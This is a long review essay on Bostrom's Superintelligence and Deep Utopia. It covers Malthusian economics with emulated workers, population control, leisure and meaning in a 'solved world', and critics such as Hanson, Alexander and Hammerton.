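Bostrom suggests that most humans in a Malthusian future might be idle rentiers, barely surviving on income from property they own. He explains in an endnote on pages 287 and 288 why people so poor would not look for work.

Suppose again that subsistence costs \$1 a day, and that an hour's work pays 1 cent. Population might seem likely to grow until capital paid each person only 90 cents, and everyone worked ten hours for the other 10 cents. But work makes people hungrier. If each hour adds 2 cents to the cost of food, someone who receives $k$ dollars from capital and works $h$ hours ends the day with

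$$(k + 0.01h) - (1 + 0.02h) = k - 1 - 0.01h$$

dollars to spare. With 90 cents from capital, a person who rests is 10 cents short, and a person who works ten hours is 20 cents short. Population therefore stops growing when capital pays each person a full dollar, and nobody works.

The result depends on the wage. At 3 cents an hour, work would more than pay for the extra food it requires, and people could survive on 90 cents from capital plus ten hours' work. If wages held up as well as they do in Restrepo's model, people in a Malthusian future would work hard, as most peasants did.

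In Bostrom's scenario, people living off their capital without working could not afford the wonderful medicines and virtual worlds around them. To save money, they might take drugs that stunted their growth and slowed their metabolism. As incomes fell further, they might end up as minimally conscious brains in vats, each saving up to pay a robot technician to clone it. AI agents could vote and manage property for them. Brain emulations would be cheaper to run, but biological brains might survive if pensions were limited to them.

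The reading group's *Superintelligence 18* argues that this is not especially likely. It says people would do well if they owned some capital, kept most of it and did not multiply too much, and that the risks of failing to do so do not seem so large. This is a reasonable view of the first few generations, but Bostrom's scenario needs selection for large families to continue for much longer, with nobody stopping it.

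### The lives of digital workers

Humans might be a small minority in this economy. If the machines that Bostrom counts as capital are conscious, their welfare could matter more than anything else about the outcome. Bostrom argues that it would make little difference whether they were slaves or free, since either way they would get only their upkeep. An employer could copy a trained emulation for a busy day and delete the copies in the evening. It could also replace a tired worker with a rested version saved earlier, which would be cheaper than letting the worker sleep. Many workers might live for only one subjective day, and employers would choose those who did not mind.

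The workers' happiness would depend on which moods made them most productive, and Bostrom says we do not know which those are. The best workers might be eager ones in beautiful virtual surroundings or anxious ones who thought only about avoiding mistakes. Hanson objects in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* that most people in history were poor without living like slaves, and that emulations need not feel hunger, cold or sickness. Another reader answers that workers who cared about comfort would lose out to workers who thought only about the job.

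In Bostrom's bleakest version, emulations hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized modules until no conscious mind is left. He calls this "a Disneyland without children", a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them.

### Whether more people make everyone richer

More people also means more ideas, and an idea is still whole however many people use it. Eden and Kuruc compare this benefit with the cost of sharing natural resources among more people. In their model, output is

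$$Y = A \cdot F(N, K, E),$$

where $N$ is labour, $K$ is capital, $E$ is natural resources and $A$ is technology, which improves when there are more people to invent things. If labour and capital double while resources stay fixed, output less than doubles. The loss is small, because natural resources earn less than 5% of world income, and that share has shown no upward trend over half a century in which population doubled. At a constant 5%, each person would lose about 3.4% of their income. Eden and Kuruc find that the gain from extra inventors is larger, so a somewhat bigger population would probably make people richer in the long run.

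This is good evidence that the world today is not too crowded to prosper. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenario, in which machines do the inventing and an extra person takes a share of the income without adding new ideas. Eden and Kuruc also consider only small changes from population sizes close to those already seen, while unlimited copying would make the population far larger.

### Limiting numbers

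According to Readsome's short summary of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argues in the book that peace or better food storage can make the average life worse in a Malthusian world. This fits his earlier remark in *Superintelligence* (p. 163) that droughts, plagues, massacres and inequality may have been all that ever lifted average welfare above the bare minimum.

Let $y$ be income as a multiple of subsistence. Suppose that each year, per thousand people, there are $30 + 10(y-1)$ births, $30 - 10(y-1)$ deaths from hunger and disease, and $v$ deaths from violence. Births equal deaths when

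$$y = 1 + \frac{v}{20}.$$

If violence kills four people per thousand, income settles at 1.2 times subsistence. If the violence ends, the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. The reasoning is sound, but peace also spares people fear and injury, and the first generations to enjoy it are better off. The effect also depends on income limiting how many children people raise, which it no longer does in rich countries.

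People would stay rich only if their numbers grew no faster than their resources. Smith reports that in *Deep Utopia* Bostrom calls for population control across national borders, since land is finite. Some steps may have to come before technology "pulls the knots so tight that no fingers can untie them". In the earlier book, on page 180, Bostrom suggests a global treaty that would guarantee everyone a standard of living and limit population. Inspectors would struggle to enforce it because digital minds can work in secret and leave little physical trace. Evolution would also favour people who found ways around the rules, so the rules would have to keep getting stricter. Bostrom concludes that an agency able to enforce treaties against powerful states would in effect be a singleton, and its makers would have to solve the control problem first.

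Besides world government and strong coordination, Hear This Idea mentions the possibility that defence might become easier than attack. Careful clans could then protect their property without a world government, but this would not help people born into clans that kept multiplying.

Limits on population also have a drawback. Hanson points out in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* that they secure abundance for existing people by keeping others from existing. Ord (2014), in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, argues that discussions of population often count the drawbacks of extra people and ignore the benefits, including the value of those people's own lives. In *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, a reply to the later book, Hanson notes that Bostrom writes little there about people who want as many descendants as possible. Selection would favour such people.

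Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, complains in his *Book review* that Bostrom brings up Malthus but gives readers too little analysis to guess whether there is a good answer. McCluskey does not think Malthus provides a strong argument against utopia, but he wants to know how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be. His complaint is fair. *New Book Summary* notes that *Deep Utopia* does not focus on the coordination problems people would have to solve on the way to utopia, and *Superintelligence* proposes population control without saying how many children people would be allowed to have.

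How many children people could raise without lowering anyone's income depends heavily on how long people live. If resources grew by 1% a year and people lived as long as they do now, each couple could raise about 2.7 children, or two if resources stopped growing. If people no longer died, 1% growth would allow one birth a year for every hundred people, and without growth there could be no births.

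## Retirement in a solved world

*Deep Utopia* assumes that people have escaped all of these dangers. On his page for the book, Bostrom supposes that they have developed superintelligence safely and used its powers well. Using them well has to include sharing the wealth with people who own no capital. He told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *The path to utopia* (2024) that the book leaves aside the control problem, the political problems of conflict and oppression, and the ethics of digital minds, so that he can ask what comes afterwards. The book therefore gives no reason to think that owners will keep their property, or that populations will stay small enough to live well on it. Bostrom thinks we should still spend most of our time making sure we get that far.

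The book is an odd mixture of philosophy and fiction. An older, imaginary Bostrom lectures for a week, one chapter per day. Students interrupt him, the power fails, and three friends who have sneaked in argue about the lectures afterwards at the public baths. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, this format let the real Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. He told Greenberg that the book has no central thesis. He hopes that people who one day have to decide what future they want, perhaps in an AI company or a government, will read it first.

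### Why people would stop working

We usually think of unemployment as a failure, but not when the people without jobs are children or pensioners. Bostrom told Greenberg that people have already turned greater wealth into free time, partly through longer childhoods and longer retirements. Neither is a perfect model for life in a solved world, where many people would never have a career to look forward to or look back on.

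Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to use leisure well, through hobbies, art, sport, nature, food and conversation. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), who reviewed the book, finds this part persuasive, especially the historical examples of such cultures. Bostrom doesn't insist that everyone use leisure nobly. Smith quotes him as saying that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be a lot better than one of deprivation or of drudgery under a nasty boss.

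The British economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to face this problem much sooner. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written during a slump that he regarded as growing pains, he predicted that in a hundred years people would be four to eight times richer and would need to work only 15 hours a week. In rich countries the average working week has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 now, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*. Bostrom guesses that people work about 25% less than in Keynes's day.

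Suppose an hour of work produces six times as much as it did a century ago. People could earn the old income in a sixth of the old hours, but most have chosen something like cutting their hours by a quarter and earning 4.5 times as much.

People have spent much of the extra income on status. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht and the other builds a 210-metre one, the first has to build again, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. People in a solved world would still want more money, but if machines do everything better and more cheaply, nobody will pay them to work. Bostrom expects close to full unemployment, with a few exceptions.

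In Restrepo's model, people could still earn a wage, so retirement would be a choice. Most people with capital would probably choose it. If a household received \$1 million a year from its investments and could earn \$50,000 by working, a year's work would raise its income by only 5%, which would do little to help it compete for status. People without capital would have to keep working, so whether humanity could retire depends more on how widely people share the wealth than on whether wages fall to zero.

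### Losing more than a job

A pensioner can still cook, keep fit, learn Italian and look after her grandchildren. In what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition, machines would do these things better too, and her effort would serve no practical purpose. Hammerton reports that Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and this wider loss "deep redundancy", and that he devotes most of the book to the latter. Tiny robots could exercise her muscles while she slept, and AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian. Her grandchildren might prefer a machine that never got tired or cross. Greenberg told Bostrom about a friend who still prefers to discuss her problems with him, although some of her other friends would rather talk to an AI.

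Bostrom compares the practical demands of life to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts together. People have always had to pay the rent and brush their teeth, and nobody knows what shape their lives would take without such demands. Agatonović (2025) adds that work has traditionally been a way for people to realize themselves, so without work they would lose that as well as an income.

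Bostrom assumes that technology would also let people alter their own minds, so anyone who felt bored or useless could remove the feeling. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains in his review that the remaining worry is that this would be cheating, because people might feel that their lives were full of meaning and be wrong.

### Five answers

The Independent reports that Bostrom sets up "five rings of defence" against a futile life. The first is pleasure, which he told Greenberg might be the most important single thing, even if there is little of interest to say about it. Alexander illustrates it with a walk through the woods at sunrise, with all the joy a parent feels at the birth of a first child, rather than the addict on a filthy mattress people tend to imagine. Bostrom suspects that many people who look down on such a life would change their minds if they tried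 it. They might, but that wouldn't prove much, because a powerful enough pleasure could win over even people with good objections.

People could also enjoy things worth enjoying, which Bostrom calls the texture of experience. His examples include contemplating beauty, understanding a truth and admiring goodness. With improved minds, people could read novels as well as the best critics do, or see the elegance of quantum physics. According to Alexander, Bostrom isn't sure whether a person who lived for a billion years would eventually run out of art that was new in any important way.

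Activities worth doing for their own sake can stay rewarding however often they are repeated. Smith mentions birdwatching and building sandcastles, and Bostrom gives the example of drinking tea. A reader may have nothing left to learn from Shakespeare after some decades, but the 162,330th cup of tea, on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. A machine can't take over for the tea drinker, who isn't trying to achieve anything.

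Bostrom suggests artificial purpose for people who want to strive and sometimes fail, and he explains it with golf. A golfer could carry the ball to each of the 18 holes by hand or send a robot, but she wants to get it there with a club. Because that rule is part of her goal, no machine can achieve the goal for her. A helicopter can already take people up Everest, but climbers don't count that as climbing it.

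A golfer invents her own purpose, and some people will want one that is more real. Bostrom thinks they can get it from other people and from their culture. If Anna cares about what Ben wants, and Ben wants her to do something herself, she has a reason to do it that she didn't invent. Greenberg gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed if their friend lets an AI write it, however good the speech is. Many traditions also require people to take part in person, and a family that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept those traditions going.

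Bostrom admits that the example of two people is "a bit hokey". Alexander finds it gimmicky, and describes a version in which one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The arrangement is also fragile if people can alter their own desires, because Ben could stop wanting the favour. Wishes that nobody can change give a firmer purpose. Alexander's example is a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. She is dead, so she can't release them from the task, and a machine can't remember her for them.

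Bostrom expects people to find more reasons of this kind once they have time to notice them. He compares them to stars, which are always there but can't be seen until the sun goes down. Today hunger, illness and injustice rightly take up most of our moral attention. Without them, it would make sense to care more about honouring ancestors or giving our lives a beautiful shape. This is plausible for people who already value such things a little, but it is harder to see why someone who finds no meaning in ritual now should find it later.

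### What the reviewers doubted

Hanson rejects the book's premise. In his reply, he calls it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control for long in a world of far more capable beings, and says he would rather know what those beings would do. Bostrom could answer that he is making no prediction. That would defend the book's reasoning, but it wouldn't address Hanson's doubt that the outcome is likely, and much of what *Superintelligence* says about competition and population supports that doubt.

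Calum Chace, a writer on AI, doubts that a world could ever be solved, because every problem people have overcome so far has revealed several new ones. He prefers the idea of a world that is very good and gets a little better each day. But unless people were better than machines at some part of solving the new problems, they would be as redundant in Chace's world as in Bostrom's.

Hanson also thinks the book's values are those of a narrow group, leftist academics in rich Western societies. People from many past civilizations would have asked about honour or the joy of conquest, and he expects future cultures to be at least as strange to us. McCluskey notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and thinks this answers the worry about purpose better than Bostrom's main arguments do, although the book mentions it only briefly. If the need for a purpose is partly a habit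 of people who have had to work, their descendants might not miss having one.

Hammerton concentrates on whether such lives could be meaningful. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Lives in a solved world would fail this test because machines would produce everything of value. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good, and he develops his own theory, on which this can be enough.

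Hammerton replies that Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh one source of value against another. If a life in utopia had far more pleasure than ours but less meaning, we would need a way to weigh the two before we could call it better. Hammerton suggests that Bostrom might say he never intended to go so deeply into the theory of value. That is a fair description of the book, but it leaves unanswered whether the added pleasure would make up for the lost meaning.

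Alexander agrees that people could be happy, but doubts that Bostrom can rely so heavily on sport and religion. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has talent or which training works best. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years, the contest would be dull. If everyone had a robot body, the richest competitor would buy the best one and win.

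Bostrom's account of golf suggests that players could ban forecasts and improved bodies, just as they ban carrying the ball. Alexander expects such rules to need intrusive policing and people to argue endlessly over what counts as an unfair advantage. Those arguments might be good for them, since Alexander himself suggests politics as a source of meaning that Bostrom barely touches on. People would have to settle the rules of their own games even if machines could settle everything else.

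He sees a similar difficulty with religion. Vastly more intelligent people might work out which religion is true. If none is, they would have no reason to worship, and if one is, going to church might feel like a routine obligation. This is a serious problem for anyone whose purpose depends on faith, but it doesn't affect someone who keeps a family custom for a grandmother's sake.

Alexander's favorite suggestion, which takes up only a few lines of the book, is Bostrom's mention of zones where people could suspend utopia, so that a climber on Everest would face a real risk of death. Alexander asks what should happen if the climber falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and calls for rescue. Always rescuing climbers would remove the danger, but never rescuing them would require a rich and peaceful society to let people die for the sake of a rule.

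Alexander's biggest complaint is that none of the stories in the book seems to take place in utopia. He isn't sure he could write one himself about people whose lives we would recognize as both happy and meaningful. Bostrom explained this kind of difficulty to Greenberg by saying that our goals come from our present situation, so a life without it looks like somebody else's. He may be right, but if so, our failure to imagine a good life in utopia is little evidence either way about whether people could have one.

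### Bostrom's position in 2026

Bostrom still thinks machines will make human labour unnecessary if things go well. He told Coda Story that people might have a role as consumers of the abundance, since even a fully automated Disneyland needs children to enjoy it. When Greenberg asked in August 2024 whether recent progress in AI had changed his views, Bostrom said it hadn't and that *Superintelligence* had held up well in broad outline.

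Bostrom has also asked how much risk people should accept to reach a solved world. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that superintelligence would extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, and calculates that launching it at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded about 97%. If a year in a solved world were only half as good as a year now, the limit would still be about 94% on the same assumptions, so the result depends far more on the length of life than on the questions in *Deep Utopia*. The calculation counts only people already alive, and Bostrom warns in the paper's preface that an overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. In his fuller models, the best choice is often to move quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full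 speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

In *WIRED* in May 2026, the journalist Steven Levy put a more immediate objection to Bostrom, that the rich would not share the abundance. Bostrom answered that everyone would get a share if governance was reasonably good. This answer repeats the assumption on which *Deep Utopia* rests, and people with the power to refuse would still have to agree to share.
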